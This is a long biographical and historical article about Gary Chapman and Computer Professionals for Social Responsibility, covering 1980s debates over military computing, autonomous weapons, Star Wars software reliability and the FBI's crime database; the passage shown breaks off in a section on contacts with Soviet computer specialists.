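# Gary Chapman: from Army Special Forces to executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

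## How did a former Special Forces medic come to lead a computer scientists' organisation?

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was an American who wrote and taught about technology policy. From the mid-1980s until about 1991 he was the first executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership group of American computer specialists who questioned the use of computers and artificial intelligence in war. Former colleagues remember him for that work and for later teaching Internet policy at the University of Texas at Austin.

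Chapman seemed an odd choice to lead CPSR. Its founders were computer researchers, and he was a political scientist who had not finished his doctorate. He had also been a medic in the Army Special Forces, known as the Green Berets, an unusual background in the peace movement.

### Army, college and Stanford

Katie Hafner's New York Times obituary, *Gary Chapman, Internet Ethicist, Dies at 58* (2010), gives the fullest chronology of his early life. Chapman was born in Los Angeles on 8 August 1952 and served as a Special Forces medic in the mid-1970s. He then attended Occidental College, a small liberal arts college in Los Angeles, graduated in political science in 1979, and went on to doctoral study in the same subject at Stanford. He left Stanford for CPSR in 1984. His family's obituary on Dignity Memorial, a funeral company's website, gives his birthplace as Hollywood, a district of Los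 Angeles, which is consistent with Hafner's account.

Accounts of Chapman's war service differ. His family described him as a veteran of Vietnam, "where he was a Green Beret". *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes him less specifically as a medic "during the Vietnam War". Severo Ornstein, the engineer who founded CPSR and hired Chapman, made the strongest claim, recalling in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015) that Chapman had been "right in the thick of the Vietnam War".

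Hafner's date makes that hard to believe. The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, so a medic of the mid-1970s would have arrived too late for the heavy fighting. The looser wording can still be true, because the war lasted until April 1975 and American law counts service up to May of that year as Vietnam-era, wherever the soldier was stationed. Chapman was also old enough for an earlier tour, having turned 18 in August 1970. But none of these accounts gives a unit, a posting or a date of enlistment, and *LBJ School Faculty Member, Renowned Internet Policy Expert Gary Chapman*, from his employer, the University of Texas at Austin, lists the service without dates. Ornstein's phrase deserves the least weight. He was in his eighties and speaking off the cuff, and he also said that Chapman had died in a kayaking accident, when Chapman had actually died of a heart attack on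 a kayaking trip.

It is safe to say that Chapman was a Special Forces medic. The best available date for his service is the mid-1970s, because it is the most specific. It is still unclear whether he ever served in Vietnam, but his discharge papers would show this.

It is unclear whether Chapman started college before or after joining the army. Gloria Duffy, an arms-control specialist who graduated from Occidental in 1975 and later sat on CPSR's board, wrote that he "had interrupted his studies" to serve (Duffy, in *My remembrance of Gary Chapman*). Hafner has him attending Occidental after the army. They could both be right if he enrolled around 1970, left for the army and returned to finish in 1979, though this fits Hafner's account only loosely. If he enlisted straight from school and first enrolled around 1975, Duffy's account is wrong. She did not overlap with him at Occidental, so her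 account is second-hand, but she had lunch with him regularly for several years in the 1980s and may well have heard it from him. Either way, he graduated as a 26-year-old veteran, older than most of his class.

### The group at Xerox PARC

CPSR began with an email. In his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein (2002) recalled that soon after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 he "began to fear for [his] life". He had spent much of his career on computers paid for by the military and had helped to build the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that grew into the Internet. By 1981 he was working at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. That October he sent his worries about nuclear war round the laboratory's internal network and announced a new discussion list. He wrote that he had been provoked by a run of irresponsible statements by Alexander Haig, then Secretary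 of State (the memoir mistakenly calls him Secretary of Defense).

Ornstein's colleagues did not discuss politics at work, so sending the message took some nerve. Some told him he had no business raising such things there, and others answered that the country had to be strong. A number agreed with him, and they started to meet.

Megan Finn and Quinn DuPont, who traced what came next in the group's archives, write in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020) that graduate students and researchers from nearby Stanford joined the talks, and that the group settled on its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened offices in the town and began a newsletter. Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) gives the same outline, with organising from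 1981 and incorporation in 1983. Writers variously date CPSR to 1981, 1982 or 1983, mostly because they count from different steps in this process.

The founders modelled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that dated from the 1960s. In the early 1980s those doctors were using their medical standing to rebut claims that people could survive a nuclear attack. CPSR's members would likewise speak about what they knew professionally, and draw their moral authority from that knowledge. CPSR also copied the doctors' structure, with local chapters that chose their own projects while the Palo Alto chapter set the national agenda. Ornstein came to think that copying the structure may have been a mistake. There are doctors everywhere, but computer researchers clustered around Palo Alto and Boston, so a national organisation had few people to recruit in Montana or Idaho.

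Members argued over how far to press the moral point. Lucy Suchman, a co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, led discussions on whether they should call military computing wrong or only show that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured the technical case.

CPSR's non-profit status narrowed its choices further. The guidelines it published when it registered made education its main work and barred it from introducing or lobbying for particular legislation. That left lectures, articles, the newsletter and the press, so much would depend on how well the group's representatives could explain technical problems to people who were not engineers.

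Members had reasons to be careful. Military money dominated American computer science, and Finn and DuPont found that some members lost opportunities because of their activism. The organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth. Managers at PARC neither supported nor threatened the group, and Xerox was known as a place where researchers could work without applying for Pentagon funds.

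### Two programmes of 1983

In the year CPSR incorporated, the American government launched two programmes that became the group's first big targets. The programmes' names were similar enough to confuse the public.

The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that funded much of the country's computer science. It covered artificial intelligence and the technology it relied on, from circuits to software to the user's screen. DARPA's first three applications were to be a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" (a computer assistant for aircrew), and a system to help manage the battles of a carrier group, an aircraft carrier and the warships that sail with it. Finn and DuPont report that DARPA's managers included these applications to satisfy the generals and justify the programme to Congress, but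 were more interested in the research. The programme cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, was far larger. Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a long-term programme to remove the threat of nuclear missiles, and a separate Pentagon organisation ran it. It cost $22 billion over eight years, and estimates at the time for a complete system ran from $400 billion to $800 billion. Computers would have had to detect an attack and almost immediately direct the interception of missiles in space. CPSR objected that software of that size would contain errors, and that nobody could find them by testing because no realistic test was possible.

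Some later accounts connect these programmes with the founding. Duffy wrote that the PARC group of 1981 worried particularly about the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command through SCI. The concern was real, but DARPA did not launch SCI until 1983, so it cannot have prompted Ornstein's message. The group already feared nuclear war, and the programmes later gave them something specific to oppose.

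SCI was the more awkward target for computer scientists because it offered funding for their own field and many of them supported it. Its supporters included other researchers at PARC who thought it could shape computing research for generations, and CPSR's members feared that it would.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made the case against it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. They argued, as quoted by Finn and DuPont, that like all computers, "artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". This is a familiar problem in engineering. Programmers can provide only for circumstances they have imagined and test only for those they can stage, and nobody knows what the machine will do outside that range. The three founders considered this a fundamental limit on reliability. If they were right, more money and better programmers could reduce the problem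 but not remove it. They concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions where the consequences could be devastating.

The conclusion applies only to the gravest decisions, not to all military computing. Of DARPA's three applications, it bears most on battle management and hardly at all on the self-driving truck. A defender of SCI could reply that officers also misjudge situations nobody foresaw, so the fair comparison is between the machine and the person it would replace or advise. To answer that, the founders' argument needs a further premise, that people are better than machines at noticing when events depart from what was expected and at holding back when they do. This premise is as much about people as about computers, but it is plausible for nuclear warning, where there might be minutes to decide and no second attempt.

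Finn and DuPont read the article as typical of early CPSR, a moral argument resting on technical expertise. The argument reached computer professionals as well as the Bulletin's readers when Computers and People (1985), a magazine for the profession, put an assessment of the "Strategic Computing Plan" by the same three writers on the cover of its May–June issue. Chapman was not one of them. CPSR already had its position on artificial intelligence in war when he arrived, and his own writing on weapons started from that position.

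### The interview

CPSR needed someone to run it. Ornstein and his wife, Laura Gould, another PARC researcher, had been doing most of the work unpaid. Ornstein told the Computer History Museum that they had planned to move to Europe when he retired from the laboratory, in 1983 or 1984, but stayed because nobody else would keep the group going. CPSR was also growing quickly, and in 1984 the trade magazine *Computing* described it as the fastest growing organisation of its type.

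The only detailed account of the appointment, in Communications of the ACM, rests on Ornstein's memory. In 1984 Chapman, then a graduate student, learned that CPSR was looking for its first executive director and asked Ornstein for an interview. Ornstein replied that it was too late because he had already settled on a candidate. Chapman insisted and got his interview. By Ornstein's account, hearing Chapman speak was enough to show that he was "the perfect person for the job", and everyone on the board agreed.

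This account comes from a tribute given after Chapman's death by the man who chose him, and such stories tend to be embellished over time. It doesn't name the other candidate. Still, the core is believable, and the detail about hearing him speak fits the job. CPSR had plenty of people who could explain why large programs fail. Its own rules required it to win arguments by educating the public, and a good speaker who had studied politics and served in the army could contribute to that in ways another computer scientist could not. The two men also agreed that too much American technology was being developed for military purposes.

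Chapman had a second connection to the disarmament world, through Occidental. One of his professors there, Larry Caldwell, had also taught Duffy, and introduced the two in the early 1980s. Duffy was then director of the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco foundation that gave money to groups working against nuclear weapons. She recalled that Chapman came to the fund in 1983–84 for a grant towards CPSR's first projects, on computing and the military. Until then, she wrote, she and her colleagues had not realised that computer professionals had anything special to contribute to the debate on nuclear war. Duffy did not claim to have helped him get the job, and on Ornstein's account Chapman got it by asking. The introduction still mattered, because it meant that CPSR's new director already knew someone who funded this kind of work.

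His military past caused some unease. Ornstein told Hafner that "eyebrows were raised everywhere" among peace activists when they heard that CPSR had hired a former Green Beret. He said that Chapman's careful and original thinking about the issues soon ended the unease. Duffy, who was fond of him, remembered his aviator glasses, a reserve she thought typical of a Green Beret, his big laugh, and a practical joke involving a man in a gorilla suit. Robert Hutchings, dean of the school where Chapman taught in Texas, told the Austin radio station KUT that he had been astonished to learn of Chapman's military service because Chapman was so mild-mannered and modest.

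The date of Chapman's appointment is less certain than most of the obituaries suggest. Duffy mentioned the hiring in the same sentence as CPSR's 1983 incorporation. Hafner wrote that Chapman left Stanford for the job in 1984, and both the ACM's magazine and the University of Texas at Austin date his directorship from that year. Douglas Schuler, who announced CPSR's dissolution in May 2013, gave 1985 in the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*.

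The best supported of these dates is 1984. The sources that agree on it may not be fully independent, because notices written shortly after a death tend to draw on the same relatives and the same curriculum vitae. But the ACM's magazine had Ornstein's own account, and the other dates are easy to explain. Duffy's sentence runs two events together, and her date for the grant request, 1983–84, fits an appointment early in 1984. Schuler was writing almost thirty years later. An appointment late in 1984 with a start in January 1985 would reconcile him with the obituaries, but Duffy's date for the grant request would then be too early, unless Chapman was raising money for CPSR before it employed him. Finn and DuPont say Chapman had held the post for six years when he announced that he was leaving, which fits either year.

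A notice in The CPSR Newsletter or the board's minutes would show the month. Stanford Libraries has both kinds of document in its 96 boxes of CPSR records.

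## What did Chapman argue about computers and weapons?

CPSR's founders had argued that computers were too unreliable to trust with decisions that could end in catastrophe. Chapman agreed, and by early 1987 he was also arguing that international law already banned weapons that chose their own targets, and that taking people out of the decision to kill was an ethical crisis in itself.

### The Robotic Ranger

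Both claims appear in David Beers's *The Divided Mind of...* (15 February 1987), a magazine article about programmers who had doubts about military work. The CIA kept a copy and declassified it in 2011, perhaps because the article's main character had left a job building a message system for the agency.

Chapman showed Beers a publicity photograph of the Robotic Ranger, an experimental vehicle from the aerospace company Grumman. It had dune-buggy wheels, two bazooka-like barrels and a video camera on top. In the caption, Grumman promised "autonomous target acquisition" and the ability to tell friend from foe. Chapman took this to mean that the machine would decide who the enemy was and then open fire.

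Beers called these machines "killer robots", a phrase Chapman did not invent. It had already appeared in the headline of Michael Rogers's *Birth of the Killer Robots* (1984), a Newsweek article about an armed prototype called the Prowler. Chapman was concerned about what such machines would mean for the people who built them. He said the machines were "the next crisis in scientific ethics", as important historically as the development of nuclear weapons, because they would remove the human component from war.

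Grumman's representatives replied that a human operator would monitor the Ranger through a three-kilometre fibre-optic cable and could override its decisions. An override is a weaker safeguard than requiring the operator to approve each shot, because he has to notice the machine's mistake and step in before it fires.

The Ranger was less advanced than either side implied. Members of a National Academies committee watched the Army test it at Fort Benning, Georgia, in June 1986. The National Academies' *Assessment of Individual Army Programs*, part of a 1987 report, describes it as "teleoperated", meaning that a soldier controlled it from a distance. Chapman was relying on a manufacturer's caption, and he seems to have read a hope about what the vehicle would do as a description of what it could already do.

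He was right about where the Army was heading, though. It planned to give later versions much more autonomy, and the committee thought that better target sensors could partly free them from constant contact with an operator. The committee also saw the cable as a serious weakness because its range was short and either side could cut it. Without the cable, Grumman's override would not work. Engineers could make the vehicle stop whenever it lost contact, but then an enemy could disable it by cutting the cable, so the Army had a practical reason to let it continue without an operator. But at the end of 1989, according to the trade report *robots in warfare*, Grumman and its competitor Martin Marietta were still developing vehicles that soldiers would steer by optical fibre or radio.

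Beers's article contains a better example of what worried Chapman. The Army had asked companies to propose "terminal homing munitions", which it described as shells and missiles that would themselves search for armoured vehicles and select which one to attack.

### Were such weapons already illegal?

Chapman told Beers that the Geneva Conventions banned weapons of this type. He had consulted experts in international law, including Telford Taylor, a retired general who had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg. He thought the case was strong enough to take to the United Nations and the World Court, and he planned a public campaign. Beers did not report which rule Chapman had in mind or what Taylor advised, so it is unclear whether Taylor agreed with him.

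As Beers reported it, Chapman's claim was too strong. The Geneva Conventions do not mention autonomous weapons. The most helpful text for his case would have been Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition that requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but the United States has never ratified it. A robot that could not make this distinction would be unlawful to use wherever civilians might be present, but an army could still use it against tanks in an empty desert. To show that the law banned the weapon altogether, Chapman had to show either that it had no lawful use or that the law requires a human to make the decision to attack.

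Later campaigners faced the same difficulty. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, argued that fully autonomous weapons would not be consistent with international humanitarian law, but cited predictions that such weapons were still 20 to 30 years away. Human Rights Watch has also relied on the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. This argument is close to Chapman's moral objection, but by making it Human Rights Watch accepts that no treaty deals with these weapons directly, and without one it is hard to prove that they are already banned.

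In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but states had not agreed on one when that year began. Without such a treaty, lawyers have to apply the general rules of war to these weapons, as Chapman did.

His plan also had a procedural problem. Only states can bring cases to the World Court, and only UN bodies can ask it for an advisory opinion, so CPSR would have needed a sympathetic government or a majority in the General Assembly. This was difficult but possible, as opponents of nuclear weapons showed when they persuaded the Assembly to ask for an opinion in 1994. The court gave that opinion two years later, but it has never ruled on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether Chapman's public campaign ever started, but CPSR did publish on the subject that autumn.

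### Fewer soldiers in battle

Chapman wrote about autonomous weapons in the Fall 1987 issue of The CPSR Newsletter. Much of what is known about his article comes second-hand, from a website that Stanford students made in the 1990s. Their bibliography lists the issue as volume 5, number 3.

The Stanford University web page *Arguments For* draws on Chapman to explain why the Pentagon wanted fewer people in combat. The deaths of American soldiers in unpopular wars had been politically damaging, and for twenty years the Pentagon had tried to reduce the need for troops to fight in person. Chapman quoted General William Westmoreland, the former U.S. commander in Vietnam, who was confident that Americans would welcome developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

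Another reason was that the Soviet Union and its allies had two or three times as many of some conventional weapons, and the United States could not expect to match their production. It could hope to win on computing, where the students, citing Chapman, put the Soviets at least five to seven years behind. A further reason was that the supply of recruits was shrinking. The students, again citing Chapman, gave a fall of about a fifth in the number of American males aged 15 to 19, from 10.7 million in 1980 to 8.6 million. Some of the reasoning that connects these points may be the students' own.

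Chapman objected that the policy could fail the soldiers it was supposed to protect. There would be fewer of them, but they would be "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems" and have less control over what happened to them. A soldier could accept this argument without being a pacifist, and it probably sounded more convincing from a former medic than from a programmer.

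Chapman's argument does not work equally well against every weapon. A soldier steering a Ranger from three kilometres away is safer than one who has to approach a tank with a missile launcher. The National Academies committee counted soldiers' survival among the main benefits of such vehicles. It also thought that cheap anti-tank robots could offset the Soviet advantage in tanks and have "a profound effect" on American nuclear strategy. The committee did not explain this remark, but NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion, so the committee probably meant that a better defence against tanks might make nuclear war less likely. This was an awkward point for a group that began from fear of nuclear war, and Chapman does not answer it in any of the quoted passages.

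The students' conclusion, also on the Stanford University site, cites Chapman for the claim that the Pentagon was spending more than $300 million a year on developing autonomous weapons. This figure is hard to check because it depends heavily on which weapons he counted as autonomous, and the students did not say. Beers reported congressional estimates that all military funding for artificial intelligence would pass $170 million in 1987. Both figures could be right, because a homing missile also needs sensors, a motor and a warhead, which would not appear in a budget for artificial intelligence.

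### The loss of human judgement

Chapman wrote that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war will produce only more ..." a line the Public Sphere Project quotes from his newsletter articles. He seems to have meant that programmers can give a machine only the rules people already have, and people do not have good rules for war. Faster and more accurate computers would not help, since they would carry out the same bad rules more efficiently.

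As with the founders' argument, the obvious reply is that people make mistakes too. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. The students were wrong to list this as the failure of an autonomous weapon, because the captain gave the order to fire. Human judgement did not prevent the deaths. The Navy's investigation found that members of the crew reported the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded it climbing.

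Chapman could have answered that the crew had only minutes to interpret a screen, and that automation had already left them little room for judgement. But almost any human error in a modern warship would then support his claim, which makes it harder to test. He would have done better to argue about responsibility. Others could question, blame or try the captain of the Vincennes. If a missile chooses the wrong target by itself, it is much less clear who should be held responsible, even if missiles make fewer mistakes than captains. Chapman does not make this argument in the surviving quotations, although it fits his complaint about removing the human component from war.

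### Computers in Battle

Chapman's largest work on weapons was *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), a book he edited with David Bellin. The library record lists Harcourt Brace Jovanovich as the publisher. Hafner's obituary lists Houghton Mifflin, an understandable mistake because that company bought Harcourt in 2007.

The fullest description of the book is *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, a message that one of its contributors, Jon Jacky (1989), sent to an online discussion group on military affairs. The book had eleven chapters and 362 pages. Ornstein opened with a "human overview", and then the historian Paul Edwards gave a history of computers and weapons. Chapman's own chapter was "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons". Alan Borning wrote about computer reliability and nuclear war, citing more than 140 works that he and his colleagues had collected over about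 five years. Eric Roberts and Steve Berlin covered SDI, and Tom Athanasiou covered artificial intelligence. Others wrote about how military money was affecting universities and the economy, and John Ladd closed with a philosophical chapter on ends and means.

Jacky later wrote in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that his chapter, on SCI, gave a short history of DARPA and showed how much American computer science owed to the agency. It then described the strain when a sponsor that had paid for general research became "militant and politicized". He was scathing about the Defense Department's answers to its critics and about the computer scientists who made excuses for the programme. He had already attacked SDI in The Atlantic in June 1985, in what he believed was the first popular article to explain that its software would be a serious problem.

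Jacky told the discussion group that the book was the most comprehensive review of its subject yet. He also called it "quite partisan" and warned that many readers might find it too political and philosophical, and that it did not describe existing weapons in technical depth. He admitted that he had an interest in praising the book, so his criticisms carry more weight than his compliments. They also suggest that the engineering question in the subtitle, "Will they work?", was a little misleading, since a good part of the book was about whether anyone should want such weapons at all.

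### Would the software work?

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, had done more than any other contributor to make the engineering case. He had sat on a panel that advised the SDI organisation on computing for battle management. In 1985 he resigned, writing that the programme's stated goals "cannot be attained". Finn and DuPont quote his impression that the money was "dazzling everyone" at the first meetings. He wrote that some of the early speakers could not hide their delight at an endless supply of technical problems.

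Parnas gave his reasons in a set of short papers and then in an article, *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985). One was that software differs from older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds under ten tonnes and under twenty, an engineer can be confident that it will hold under fifteen, because small changes in the load have small effects. In software, one wrong character can make a program fail completely in a situation only slightly different from those tested. Programmers usually find and correct such faults over years of use, but SDI would have had to work the first time.

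CPSR circulated Parnas's reports, although he did not share all of its objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. This probably made him more useful to the group, since nobody could easily dismiss a Pentagon adviser as a peace activist. The panel he had left disagreed with him, concluding at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts, which engineers could test separately. The dispute also reached the second issue of the online *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), which included contributions from Parnas and the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy.

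Parnas's argument is strong against SDI but much weaker against the weapons that Chapman showed to Beers. The Army could test a Ranger repeatedly and repair what went wrong. If one failed in battle, it might kill the wrong people, but it would not lose a nuclear war. Tests could still mislead. The National Academies committee noted that DARPA's self-driving vehicle was learning to avoid hay bales on flat ground, not to cross the rough country it would face in war. But better tests could eventually meet this objection, so Chapman's case against battlefield robots depended on his claims about law and human judgement.

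### The case for Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched SCI, promised that advances in machine intelligence would greatly increase both national security and economic strength. Pentagon officials also denied that they wanted to remove people. According to a news report by Schwartz on the 1985 budget, they told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. That description was reasonable for the pilot's associate, but Chapman could fairly have asked what collaboration meant for a missile that chose its own target.

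Mark Stefik, a colleague of CPSR's founders at Xerox PARC, gave the most considered defence of DARPA's programme. In *Strategic computing at DARPA*, Stefik (1985) judged it ambitious and perhaps flawed by its tight schedule and by problems of definition, "but basically sound". This does not directly contradict Chapman, since someone could think the research worth funding and still not want a machine to decide whom to kill.

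Researchers disagreed about the effects of military funding. Brian McCune, whose company was working on the self-driving vehicle, told Beers that defence offered the hardest and most stimulating problems. Others told Fred Weingarten, who was directing a study of the field for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, that they had to give up long-term work for short-term military projects if they wanted funding. Chapman said that specialists in artificial intelligence were joining CPSR's 280-member Palo Alto chapter in disproportionate numbers.

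SCI did not achieve all that DARPA had hoped. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the standard history of the programme, calls its results mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. That supports the critics' doubts about the schedule, which Stefik had shared, but not the founders' larger claim that there was a fundamental limit on how far anyone could trust such machines, because a goal that is out of reach in one decade may be achievable later.

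## How did Chapman run CPSR, and with whom?

People listened to CPSR because its members understood computers. Chapman was not a computer scientist, though he could argue about law and the treatment of soldiers on his own authority. As executive director, he raised money for the specialists' work, explained it to outsiders and edited the newsletter that kept members in touch.

After Chapman's death, two colleagues described how he worked. Duffy wrote that he "tirelessly spoke, wrote articles, and met with leaders" in different fields to teach them how computing affected military programmes. Marc Rotenberg, who ran CPSR's Washington office, said in Hafner's obituary, *Gary Chapman, Internet Ethicist, Dies at 58*, that Chapman "helped many distinguished computer scientists articulate their concerns". Neither mentioned anything he did badly, as is usual in tributes. But both remembered him as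 a go-between, and this is probably accurate because Duffy met him as a funder in California, while Rotenberg worked with him from Washington.

### Explaining other people's expertise

CPSR's main objection to Star Wars was that nobody could realistically test its software, which was hard to explain in a short talk. In 1987 the group put together a training packet for its speakers. Finn and DuPont quote the packet's description of Star Wars as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly to an attack. Listeners could work out the danger from that phrase alone. When American warning systems gave false alarms in 1979 and 1980, officers had time to check them, but a system that fired as soon as it detected an attack would leave no time for that. It is unclear whether Chapman wrote the packet, but specialists needed this kind of help from their staff.

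Other people also spoke for CPSR. Steve Berlin, of the Boston chapter, toured the country with a slide and audio show about the risks of computers in war. Using members as speakers let audiences question someone who knew from experience how programs go wrong.

Chapman was less reliable when he judged a machine himself, as he had with the Robotic Ranger. A robotics engineer would probably have asked first whether a soldier was steering it.

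He did join the specialists' own discussions. Peter Neumann, who moderated the online forum on computer risks, recalled that Chapman had contributed to two of its early issues as CPSR's director. In the same note, which survives in an online repost titled *a bit ot and a bit of an eugology*, Neumann wrote that Ornstein had created CPSR and that Chapman and Rotenberg had then led it. Formally, volunteers led it through the board and the president, but Chapman and Rotenberg were paid to do the work full-time, so outsiders probably dealt with them most.

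### Funders, founders and officers

Duffy worked at the Ploughshares Fund when Chapman asked it for a grant. She did not say whether the fund approved his request, though Finn and DuPont confirm that foundations supported CPSR in its early years. After leaving the fund she joined CPSR's board and, by her own account, worked closely with Chapman on building up the organisation. She had also started an arms control research institute, Global Outlook, around the corner from CPSR's office in Palo Alto. She and Chapman could therefore discuss how to run small non-profit groups, and she knew from her work at the fund how a foundation judged applications.

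Ornstein edited the newsletter with Chapman. Chapman's main idea about research policy was that government money for computer science should come through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, instead of the Pentagon. Ornstein told the Computer History Museum that Chapman "had the right idea". He also said the military had ended up paying because the average senator, who knew nothing about computers and had little reason to fund them, would listen to anyone who promised better bombing.

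If Ornstein was right about Congress, Chapman's plan could have reduced funding for computer research, because legislators who had supported it for military purposes might have approved much less money for it as science. Ornstein thought the field would have grown far more slowly without government money. Chapman needed to give Congress a civilian reason to fund the research, which he later tried to do with the 21st Century Project.

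Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, was a founding member of CPSR and its president by the autumn of 1989. He was known for his early work on getting computers to understand English. This made him valuable to a group that criticised military artificial intelligence, because it was hard to dismiss him as uninformed. Winograd was a volunteer and Chapman was paid, but it is unclear how they divided the work.

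Eric Roberts, another computer scientist and a contributor to *Computers in Battle*, was CPSR's secretary in 1989 and became president in 1990. He told Hafner about a 1988 board meeting at Stanford where the normally soft-spoken Chapman banged his fist on the table to make a point. "Just at that moment we had an earthquake," Roberts said. The story suggests that Chapman had his own views about what CPSR should do and argued for them with the board that employed him.

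### Civil liberties by accident

Chapman could also influence CPSR's direction by choosing what went into The CPSR Newsletter. Local chapters picked their own projects, so the newsletter was one of the few things that all members shared. Much of it was about weapons. It advertised Parnas's papers on Star Wars, which CPSR sold, and published an article by him in 1986.

In the mid-1980s Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety, so they decided to publish the good articles they were receiving about computers and civil liberties, a new subject for CPSR. Chapman described this in a December 1987 email, cited by Finn and DuPont, and said that the work began by accident and that nobody had set out to make a difference in that area. After the articles appeared, civil liberties campaigners started to see CPSR as an ally.

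CPSR gave readers of its newsletter a different explanation. In the Winter 1986 issue, which carried several of the articles, it announced that privacy and civil liberties would join the military topics, and that "this area of concern has always been part of CPSR's charter". This was defensible, because CPSR's founding statement said that its members were concerned about the effect of computers on society, which covers almost anything. But Chapman's email is better evidence of why the work started. He had little to gain by making his own decision look unplanned, whereas CPSR had to reassure people who had joined to oppose nuclear weapons. In 1983, before Chapman arrived, Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter had complained of a drift away from "the nuclear issue".

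Finn and DuPont found that few members were enthusiastic about civil liberties at this stage, so the editors were more committed to the issue than most of the membership. Some of the founders later thought the group had gone too far in this direction.

### The FBI's database

The new work soon focused on the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a central database run by the FBI. Police across the country use it to check, for example, whether a driver they have stopped is wanted for a crime. In the late 1980s it held about 19.4 million files and handled some 700,000 checks a day, and the FBI was planning a major upgrade.

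CPSR's members had been watching the database since they first took up civil liberties. They objected to it on privacy grounds and also argued, as they had about weapons, that the system was too unreliable and could point to the wrong people. At 700,000 checks a day, just one error per thousand checks would mean 700 mistakes daily.

Police repeatedly arrested Terry Dean Rogan, a Michigan man, by mistake because an escaped prisoner had used his name and the Los Angeles police had entered a murder warrant for Rogan in the database. In 1987 a federal court ruled that Los Angeles had violated his rights. Stanford Libraries' list of CPSR's papers includes a folder titled "Computer snafu ruled rights violation", probably about this case.

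The argument from errors is weaker here than it was against Star Wars. The FBI could find and correct mistakes during daily use, so the argument supports better checks on the records more than it supports stopping the upgrade. It also does not apply to the most controversial part of the plan, a tracking facility that would have let the FBI monitor people's movements even if they had not been charged with a crime, presumably by noting where and when an officer checked a suspect's name. A tracking system that made no mistakes would threaten privacy more than an unreliable one. To oppose tracking, CPSR had to argue about what the police should be allowed to know, and knowledge of computers was only partly relevant to that.

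CPSR produced a report on the planned system in 1988 and testified to a House subcommittee in 1989. According to a message that Roberts sent to members in 1991, the report received public credit for the FBI's decision to drop the tracking facility. Finn and DuPont quote this message in an endnote, which gives the correct version, but their main text says that the FBI "dropped NCIC" because of CPSR's analysis. That is wrong, because the database still exists and the upgraded version went into service in 1999.

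Even that may overstate CPSR's part a little. Roberts, the group's president, was writing to members during a crisis and had good reason to remind them of a success. Other opponents also had influence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was involved, and its chief legislative counsel, Jerry Berman, debated the planned expansion with an FBI assistant director at Stanford. But Berman said there that the country needed computer professionals "acting like public interest lawyers" to keep the FBI responsible, which suggests he thought CPSR had contributed something the ACLU's own lawyers could not.

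Specialists and volunteers seem to have done most of the work on the report. CPSR's papers include folders for a task force under Mary Karen Dahl's name, an expert panel, and the database. The database folder is labelled "Redell", probably for the computer scientist David Redell. Another folder is titled "Edwards letters", and these were probably to or from Don Edwards, the California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FBI on civil liberties. Chapman's name is not in any of these titles. His clearest contribution came earlier, when he and Ornstein published the articles that brought CPSR to the attention of civil liberties campaigners.

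### An office in Washington

This kind of work was easier to do near Congress, and CPSR's Washington chapter grew into a second office under Rotenberg. He was a lawyer who had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Finn and DuPont say CPSR hired him because he could lobby officials directly. Chapman was good at explaining computer scientists to the public, while Rotenberg knew how congressional staff worked and what they needed from an expert.

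CPSR's original guidelines ruled out lobbying for particular legislation. Some of its work in Washington stayed within them. Under American tax law, a charity that gives technical advice at a committee's written request is not lobbying, so expert testimony can be a form of education. But CPSR also lobbied, which was a change for the group. It led a successful campaign to make SEMATECH, a group of computer-chip companies partly funded by the Pentagon, consult environmental organisations and labour unions. Chapman wrote about this campaign in 1991, but his role in it is unclear.

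### Contacts with Soviet specialists

Hafner wrote that under Chapman CPSR gained "international reach". Its part in exchanges with Soviet computer specialists may be an example. American private citizens had been making such contacts for several years. Bruce Damer, one of Ornstein's interviewers at the Computer History Museum, said his friend Joel Schatz went to Moscow in 1985 and set up an email system there.

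The Association for Computing Machinery, the profession's largest organisation, was slower to allow contacts with the Soviet Union. It had banned them in 1981, mainly because of the invasion of Afghanistan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), a column of short news items, it was planning to lift the ban in July 1989 because human rights and scientific freedom had improved.

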